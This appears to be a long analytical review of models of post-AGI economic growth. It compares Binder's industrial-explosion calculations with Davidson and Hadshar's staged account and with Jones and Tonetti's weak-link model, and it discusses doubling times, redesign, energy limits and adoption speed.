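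At the costs expected for 2030, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow at 0.45 a year with solar panels and batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power. Its doubling time would be 17 to 18 months even if construction were instant. The third row of the table is meant to cover the switch to clean energy, but its 0.70 is far above either figure. The "one year" headline figure therefore applies to an economy that still runs mostly on fossil fuels. The solar case also assumes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was too little after a reader objected.

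The table assumes an average construction lag of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Binder thinks the average lag is about half the construction time, since the last materials arrive just before a factory opens. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so its lag would be less than three months. Binder's six-month lag for buildings is therefore cautious if robot crews can build as fast as Tesla did, and about right if a factory takes a year.

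People will want to consume some of the output instead of reinvesting it. Binder uses a standard formula for the best balance between consumption and growth, which gives a growth rate of (g − ρ)/θ. The discount rate ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. His figures fit ρ = 0.1 and θ = 1.5, which cut the growth rate roughly in half. He thinks this may be too pessimistic, because countries and companies that consumed half their output would soon fall behind rivals that consumed less. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years.

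### Why growth would start slowly

Today's economy would need a different mix of output to grow rapidly. Machinery is 1.1% of US output and would be about 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Construction would rise from under 5% to almost 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates the quickest way to shift from today's mix to that one while keeping consumption at its current level.

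He judges progress by energy output, because everything else needs energy and it is the slowest of the essential industries to expand. Power stations already take up a large share of the economy, so there is less spare capacity to redirect to them, and each one needs a lot of equipment. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Machinery output would double within months, because so little of it exists now. At first, the shortage would be of machines that make other machines.

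A simpler calculation shows why even small investors could start the process. Suppose an automated sector starts with nothing, reinvests all its output and grows at 0.6 a year, while the rest of the economy gives it a fixed share of annual output. Suppose it matches the old economy once its equipment is worth three years of today's output. If the share is 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, the sector catches up in 4.5 years. If the share is 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Making the investment 130 times smaller less than triples the wait because most of the growth comes from the sector's own output.

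Scrapping old assets would hardly speed up growth. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but much of it is housing, and people still use most of the rest. Binder finds that reusing what could be spared would gain a few months at most. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth either, because the machine makers cannot expand any faster.

### Changing the recipes when people leave

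The first two parts replace workers but keep every recipe as it was in 2017, which amounts to substitution across a whole economy. In the third part, on redesign, Binder asks how much faster growth would be if owners changed their recipes because they no longer had workers, using only methods that exist or once existed.

He first gives each industry its own construction lag, which counts the time needed to make a thing but not the time buyers wait for it. A large transformer takes about three months to build, although buyers may wait years. His fast scenario removes permits and paperwork and has robots build around the clock, although concrete and furnace linings still need time to cure. With these lags and the 2017 recipes, the economy grows at a rate of 0.68 a year. Permits took several years in some of the power projects described earlier, so a starting point without them already assumes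 a large political change.

#### Offices, cabs and canteens

Binder went through the purchases and equipment of all 398 industries and removed the costs of having people present. He cut offices, shops and hotels entirely, along with purchases such as a mining company's staff lunches. He kept factories, warehouses and vehicles but made them 10% cheaper, because they would no longer need toilets, locker rooms, car parks, driver's cabs or dashboards. He removed only part of the spending on lawyers, accountants and consultants, since an automated company would still need audits and a strategy. He calls the share he removed a crude estimate.

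The cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, so the economy doubles in a little over nine months instead of twelve. If construction took no time, they would raise it from 0.79 to about 1.15, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In a one-industry economy, this second increase would be like making the same output with about 31% less equipment and materials.

Most of the saving comes from owned and rented offices, and then from management and administrative services. The factory floor contributes much less. The 10% is a rough figure and may be too low for buildings where robots can pack things more tightly, as they do in Amazon's warehouses. But the larger saving depends on AI replacing the people who run and administer production.

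#### Equipment built to wear out

Fast growth also favors cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because they free resources for growth now. In an economy growing at 0.7 a year, total output rises more than a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine's own output is a negligible share of the total for most of that time. In this invented example, the yearly cost of a machine is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the share of the machine that wears out each year.

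| Machine | Price | Life | Yearly cost at 5% interest | Yearly cost at 70% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable | $100 | 30 years | $8 | $73 |
| Cheap | $70 | 8 years | $12 | $58 |

The fast-growing economy would favor the cheap machine over the durable one, which is the better buy at today's interest rates. There are limits to how cheap equipment can get, because a foundation has to carry its load and a power line has to be thick enough for its current. Binder estimates that redesigning equipment up to these limits would raise the rate from 0.68 to a little under 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from cheaper buildings. He used Anthropic's model Claude to estimate the limits for each type of equipment. No measurements support them, and he is not sure that they are achievable.

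#### More robots, fewer machines

Two other changes depend on cheap labour and better management. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the current wage, so factories could use more labour and less machinery. The size of the shift depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one replaces the other. If it were 0.5 and labour became 12.5 times cheaper relative to machinery, a factory would use about 3.5 times as much labour per machine. In his calculation, half of the industries cut their machinery per unit of output by more than 50%.

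He seems to trust this calculation least and warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously. The studies behind it measured how factories responded to small changes in wages, and he applies their results to a collapse in the price of labour.

For management, he uses a government finding that a manufacturing plant in the top tenth produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He assumes that better management, research, software and skills could close only a third of that gap, and that half of this gain would merely save labour, which is already cheap. The effect on growth is therefore modest.

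#### Recipes from 1947

Since 1947, American manufacturers have improved mostly by replacing workers with machinery. This raised output per worker, but it also increased the equipment needed per unit of output, and the maximum growth rate if labour were free fell by more than half. Older production methods could therefore suit a robot economy better than current ones.

Binder's example is a steel mill that employed 50 workers in 1947 and five in 2017. Suppose, with invented costs, that the old mill needs $5 million of machinery and the new one $9 million for the same output. Workers cost $60,000 a year each, and machinery costs 10% of its price a year in interest and wear. The old mill then costs $3.5 million a year and the new one $1.2 million. If a $30,000 robot replaces each worker, the old mill needs $6.5 million of equipment and the new one $9.15 million, so the old design becomes the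 better investment.

The calculation picks the cheapest recipe for each industry from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Binder could compare only 97 of the 398 industries across time, because electricity and aluminium have changed little but accountancy is very different from what it was in 1947. An industry that uses an old recipe must also use suppliers from the same year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter has to use 1972 builders and law firms. The calculation always uses 2017 robots and computing.

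| Recipes, with fast construction | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipes | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Human-presence overhead removed | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Overhead removed, older recipes for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older recipes for all 97 industries, overhead removed, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

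Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about removing the overhead. The comparison of old recipes is most reliable for goods measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours and least reliable for machinery, where he has to compare inflation-adjusted sales.

These results complicate the case for purpose-built machines. A fixed arm with its own fixtures replaces labour with equipment, which is worthwhile as long as labour is expensive. If general-purpose robots became very cheap and equipment became scarce, an owner might prefer more robots with simple tools, and might deliberately redesign a factory to resemble one from 1947, staffed by many humanoids.

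### Power as the tightest limit

In the fourth part of the series, Binder compares how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own equipment, including everything its suppliers need. If the economy runs on today's solar panels, electricity is by far the slowest, at about 1.6 years, and the economy's growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48. Binder has not recalculated what a solar economy would gain from older recipes, but the gains are likely to be much smaller, because a leaner steel mill adds little to growth when electricity is the limit.

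He then sketches a solar power system designed to copy itself quickly. The panels are thin films made to last one year instead of 25, since most of the material in a normal panel is there to survive decades of weather. The system, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to build it. It could double in about 16 days, counting the factories that make it and the time they take to build. The design, which Claude helped to develop, uses a kind of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make at scale.

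The 16 days limit only how fast the power supply could grow. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could grow more slowly, but he has no comparable estimate for them.

### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar described a similar process a year earlier in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines build things at the scale of atoms. The main difference is that Binder's model starts at the second stage.

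*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. Workers with sensors and constant advice might become twice as productive, and better-run companies three times as productive. The number of manual workers could double if office workers who lost their jobs to AI took up manual work. Together these gains multiply to 12, which the paper rounds down to ten. It says this could happen "within a few years".

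I think the estimate is too high. The three gains overlap, since a company's productivity depends partly on that of its workers. More workers also need more machines. If labour accounts for two-thirds of production and the machinery stays the same, four times as much effective labour raises output only about 2.5 times. Adding the gain of about 12% that Binder allows for better management brings the total to less than threefold. Running the machines for more hours would raise this, but electricity supply is also a constraint. Binder's fully automated economy needs about four years to double its electricity supply, so a tenfold rise in output in a similar time would require far less electricity per unit of output.

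For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and other machines would double in number in about a year. US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this because they expect AI to manage the factories better. Their agreement with Binder is weaker evidence because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the method. Their other estimate, based on how long a robot takes to earn back its cost, starts at five months and rises to about a year after several rough adjustments.

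Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper to make. If the first three doublings of the robot population take a year each, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the next three take six months each, and so on. These times add up to six years, after which the formula gives infinite growth, so some physical limit has to take over. They estimate that limit from biology, where fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. Binder's solar calculation gives a similar range and is a sounder basis for the limit, since it counts the materials and energy that machines need.

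Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* also raised the time solar panels take to generate as much energy as was used to make them. One reply was that the laws of physics do not require it to take as long as it does now, because duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles within days. That example shows only that sunlight can power fast growth, since duckweed, unlike industry, does not have to make steel. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

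### What the calculation takes for granted

The tables are in dollars, not tonnes, but a change in prices alone would not change the growth rate. Suppose the price of steel rises by half in the two-industry economy. Making $1 of machines now uses $0.75 of steel, while a steelmaker needs only $1 of machinery per $1 of steel. The economy still needs $125 of machinery to make another $100 of machinery.

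Grouping different products together is a bigger problem, since a dollar of "machinery" in 2017 bought a mix of goods unsuited to a robot economy. When Binder used 71 broad industries instead of 398, the day-and-night rate fell from 0.79 to 0.71, which is not enough to overturn the result. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, although the country imports many of the goods that a self-sufficient economy would have to make.

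Binder gives his results in physical output because money would be a poor measure. The economist Philip Trammell argues that once robots can copy themselves, prosperity could grow explosively without GDP doing so, or the other way round.

The faster results assume that owners can combine the best methods of several decades, and nobody has built an economy that way. Binder reduces this problem by tying each old method to its original suppliers. He also leaves the cheap-labour calculation out of the historical one, because both count the same saving. An overlap between the savings from cheaper equipment and older methods is harder to rule out, because a 1947 mill may already have been cheaper to build than a modern one. Old methods could also produce goods that modern customers would reject. I put more weight on the rates of 0.88 and 1.12 than on those above 1.5.

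Some readers thought advanced chips would hold growth back, because doubling chip output every year would mean expanding a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. One reader answered that chips might become the limit after several doublings even if they weren't at first.

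The result depends heavily on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central estimate is that one server replaces about 130 people, so replacing the roughly 160 million American workers would take around $500 billion of servers and data centres. The plausible range in his source extends to a hundred times as much computing. That would cost about $50 trillion, as much as all the buildings and equipment in the country, and the result would then depend mainly on chips. Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase could slow growth badly, but he expects the cost of computing to fall fast enough to make this temporary.

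Another objection is that nobody would want so many goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. After that, growth would need some other purpose, such as competition between states. He expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it, because a state that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than one that did not. This competition makes a worldwide ban difficult, but delays to permits and grid connections are much easier to impose. Even a few years of delay would matter when the economy could double every year.

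Binder's model assumes that machines can do every job that production needs. He says that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that this will not happen, which is a claim about technology. He is right that his result doesn't depend on new science, but it depends heavily on this assumption. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but thinks he says very little about how likely it is. Some tasks might still need people, but Binder answers that workers could move to those tasks. If people had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Economists such as Jones and Tonetti, who emphasize how tasks that do not improve limit growth, are less optimistic.

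## The weak-link model of growth

Binder's economy can double every year because machines do every job in it. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study what happens while some jobs still need people. They conclude that automation will speed up growth, but that the large gains will probably take decades.

The weak-link model treats production as a chain of tasks. A *weak link* is an essential task that does not improve when the others do. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal, called an O-ring, brittle. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, in which the most fragile part of a process limits the whole.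 Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives industrial examples, such as supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic and the ASML machines that chip factories depend on.

### What free tasks are worth

Suppose a firm has 100 equally paid workers who make 100 bicycles a week, and two of them write software. If software became free, those two could join the others, and 100 people would do the work that 98 did before. Output would rise by about 2%. If machines took over 95 of the jobs, all 100 people could share the work of the remaining five, and the firm would make 2,000 bicycles a week. In general, making a share s of costs free multiplies output by

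1/(1 − s)

This assumes that the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions, that freed workers can do the remaining tasks, and that the supply of machines and materials keeps up.

Binder replied to his critics that output could grow 20-fold if people had to do one task in 20, which is what this formula gives when s = 0.95. His dispute with Jones and Tonetti is therefore mostly about how large s will become and how soon. A 20-fold rise is a little over four doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in just over four years. After that, growth would depend on how quickly people got better at the tasks they still did.

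Jones also uses a chain of 20 links and says that making 17 of them infinitely strong can have modest effects, but the formula gives a rise of nearly sevenfold. The two results differ mainly because Jones and Tonetti's simplest calculation ignores what the freed workers do next.

That calculation also allows some substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.3. At 0, tasks would be combined in fixed proportions, and at 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task would make output unlimited. If the freed workers stay idle, output is multiplied by [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)). If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour. This multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s), so the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ).

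| Share of costs made free | Fixed proportions, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 33% (half of all pay) | 1.5 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| 85% (17 links in 20) | 6.7 | 2.3 | 15 |
| 95% (19 links in 20) | 20 | 3.6 | 72 |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row to estimate the effect of free cognitive work, and report a gain of 18% (19% before rounding down). The blog Conversable Economist reports a newer version, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The newer estimate matches an elasticity of 0.2 if everyone who lost their work stays idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, GDP would more than double at the same elasticity.

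Neither assumption is realistic on its own. An accountant cannot retrain as an electrician in a week, but half of the country's office staff will not stay idle for 30 years. The idle column is a better guide to the first few years, and the moving columns are a better guide to later decades. Jones and Tonetti's longer simulations let labour move to the remaining tasks.

Labour can stay valuable in the tasks that AI does not take over, as in radiology. Jones notes that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, and that they earn more. Software that reads scans gives radiologists more time for their other work. Where AI takes over the whole job, as it may for Uber drivers, Jones expects wages to fall.

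Jones and Tonetti choose a low elasticity for two reasons. First, most studies of how easily machinery replaces labour find values below one, and a review of many such studies gives an average of 0.3. Second, the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share rose. The data end before most of the spending on AI data centres, so the share may have risen since.

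### What automation did for past growth

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how far each task was automated in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry.

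In the model, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, if a machine and a worker both cost $10 per unit on the day of the switch, the machine would cost about $7 ten years later for every $10 the worker costs.

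Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The machines doing a third of the work would have kept getting cheaper, but they would have mattered less and less because the other two-thirds held output back.

The 87% is sensitive to the elasticity. It falls to 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% at 0.5, where a figure above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. ChatGPT's answers matter even more. If the true automation rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' measured lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1,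 and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it with better instructions.

### The simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces new ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the slower of two scenarios, machines keep the lead over people that they have had since 1950. In the faster one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points a year. Jones calls this "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

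The authors warn that their numbers may change, and the numbers have already changed. The figures in the May row come from Jones's slides, except for the elasticity, which comes from the blog Bayesian Investor. The blog discusses the version of the paper with the same 13% growth rate.

| Version (2026) | Elasticity | Slower scenario: output above the old trend in 2060 | Faster scenario: growth in 2040 |
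|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 19% | not simulated |
| March | 0.3 | 13% | 9.6% |
| May | 0.2 | 15% | 13% |

At 13% growth a year, income would double in less than six years, still far slower than in Binder's model. If people never became indispensable for any task, income in the March version's faster scenario would become infinite by about 2060, so some limit outside the model would have to stop the growth earlier.

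The faster scenario also starts in 2020, with growth of 4.7% a year in the May version. The United States has not sustained that pace. The dates are therefore better read as the number of years after a break from past growth, which has not yet appeared in the data.

The two scenarios differ in how quickly s rises. At a steady 1.7% a year, machines would need about 175 years to take over 95% of the tasks that people do now. At the computer industry's 4.2%, they would need about 70. Automation happens faster in the simulations because the rate rises as research speeds up.

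The very long run is much less certain. Jones and Tonetti simulate three outcomes, in which machines eventually do every task, never do the last 3%, or come ever closer to doing everything. In the slower scenario, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. Growth then depends on Φ, their measure of how strongly extra output leads to further output through new ideas and machines. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1 and machines only approach full automation, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth.

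Φ was 1.40 in January and 0.95 in March. With population growth of 1%, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, while 0.90 would give 9%. A small revision to Φ can therefore greatly change the forecast for the distant future, but the forecast for 2060 has stayed between 13% and 19% above the trend.

### Tasks that redesign removes

Jones and Tonetti's model contains a fixed list of tasks, and each must be something that people have always done. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The model can add new ways of doing a task but cannot drop a task. Jones and Tonetti also considered adding new tasks, and point out that these could lower output by adding weak links.

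In the formula, eliminating a task has the same effect as automating it at no cost. In practice, though, a firm can sometimes eliminate a task that no machine can do, as Tesla did with its fibreglass mats.

Jones and Tonetti give five examples of tasks that people will probably still do for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Redesign could shrink at least two of these tasks. Rewiring is difficult because old walls hide the cables, but a builder could put a new house's cables in channels that a simple robot can reach. A company that buys its supplier no longer has to negotiate with it. The patient, the children and the sports fans want a person, so changing the layout would not remove those jobs.

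The fixed list also affects the historical estimates. ChatGPT was asked for tasks that the industry carried out both in 1950 and today, so the list leaves out any task that a redesign removed in between. The model would most likely count the gains from removing such tasks as growth from "other" causes. Jones and Tonetti estimate that these causes and people's own improvement together contributed at most −0.1% a year, which suggests that redesign of this kind added little. But if ChatGPT overstated the automation rate twofold, that upper limit rises to 1.1% a year, almost all of the 1.2% by which productivity grew. The data therefore don't establish whether redesign contributed almost none of this growth or most of it.

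Factory electrification is a better test, because both the cost of power and the gains from rebuilding are on record. Fuel was at most 3% of a product's cost, so by the formula even free power would have raised output by only about 3%. The gains of 20 to 30% that manufacturers often reported would have required tasks worth 17 to 23% of costs to become free. Motors automated far less work than that, but they let owners drop tasks such as tending the shafts and carrying parts between badly placed machines. Even half the reported gain would be several times larger than cheaper power could explain.

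The same may apply to software. Its 2% share of GDP is a good measure of s only if firms change nothing else when software becomes free. If free software lets a firm reorganise its purchasing, scheduling and inspection, the relevant share is the cost of all that work as a fraction of GDP.

Electric factories took about forty years to spread and did not raise the long-run growth rate. Conversable Economist notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, even as electrification, antibiotics and computers arrived. Perhaps a steady supply of such inventions was needed just to maintain that rate, in which case AI may only keep growth at about 2%.

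### Whether AI breaks the pattern

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the January version contained little that is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks together, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at bottlenecks. These reasons get stronger as automation proceeds. In the bicycle firm, the last five jobs start as 5% of the wage bill but become all of it once the other 95 are free, so the firm then gains far more by automating or removing them. The March version added the faster scenario but kept the single stock of ideas, so the objection still applies.

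Coey also argues that AI may make research easier. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, and they set the strength of this effect, ϕ, at −2. Raising ϕ to −1 would increase Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. But the January simulation already had a Φ of 1.40, and it still put output in 2060 only 19% above the trend. Easier research would not bring fast growth soon unless it also dealt with the weak links.

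Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third kind of input, alongside people and machines. This would change little by itself, because machines in the model can already do any task at which they are cheaper. It matters more whether AI can do the tasks at which machines are now worst. His point about joint work is stronger. The model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, but much AI today helps a person do the task. If AI made electricians faster at rewiring old houses, the weak link itself would improve. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

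Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects robots that can do general physical work to arrive around 2030. It argues that the elasticity of substitution no longer matters once no weak link needs human labour. Binder's model supports much of this argument. His basic calculation assumes that inputs are used in fixed proportions, which allows even less substitution than Jones and Tonetti do. The modelled economy still grows quickly because it can build more of everything it needs. Poor substitution slows growth when the scarce input is people, because factories cannot increase their number.

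The date is harder to defend because Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and claims that the trend carries over to physical work. METR's tasks are done on computers, and humanoid robots in factories are still slow and error-prone. The blog calls these ordinary hardware engineering problems, which may be right, but ordinary engineering took General Motors and Tesla longer than they had planned. A robot good enough for most tasks would also still leave some for people to do.

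Some weak links are not tasks a robot could take over. Conversable Economist mentions organisational and political change, as well as land and natural resources, which AI cannot create. Permits and grid connections are already weak links of this kind.

### How fast AI spreads

In the model, a firm switches to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper. Real owners often wait, as they did before replacing line shafts. Jones and Tonetti's figures already include some of this delay, because they are estimates of how much work machines had actually taken over. Past delays may be a poor guide to future ones if AI systems can install themselves or if their owners are mostly new firms.

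The historical evidence mostly points to slow adoption. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) dates the end of factory electrification to the 1940s. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for driverless cars in 2005. Software that answers questions can reach millions of people much faster than a new vehicle can, but the redesigns in this report mostly need new equipment.

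Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' growth forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Evidence that factories were automating or removing their last human tasks would therefore settle more of the disagreement than faster progress on AI tests would.

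Growth statistics will probably be slow to provide that evidence. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that earlier technologies showed up in economic data years or decades later, after businesses had changed how they worked. Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario predicts ordinary growth in 2026, but growth might also look ordinary in the years just before an industrial explosion, since Binder's automated sector would start very small.
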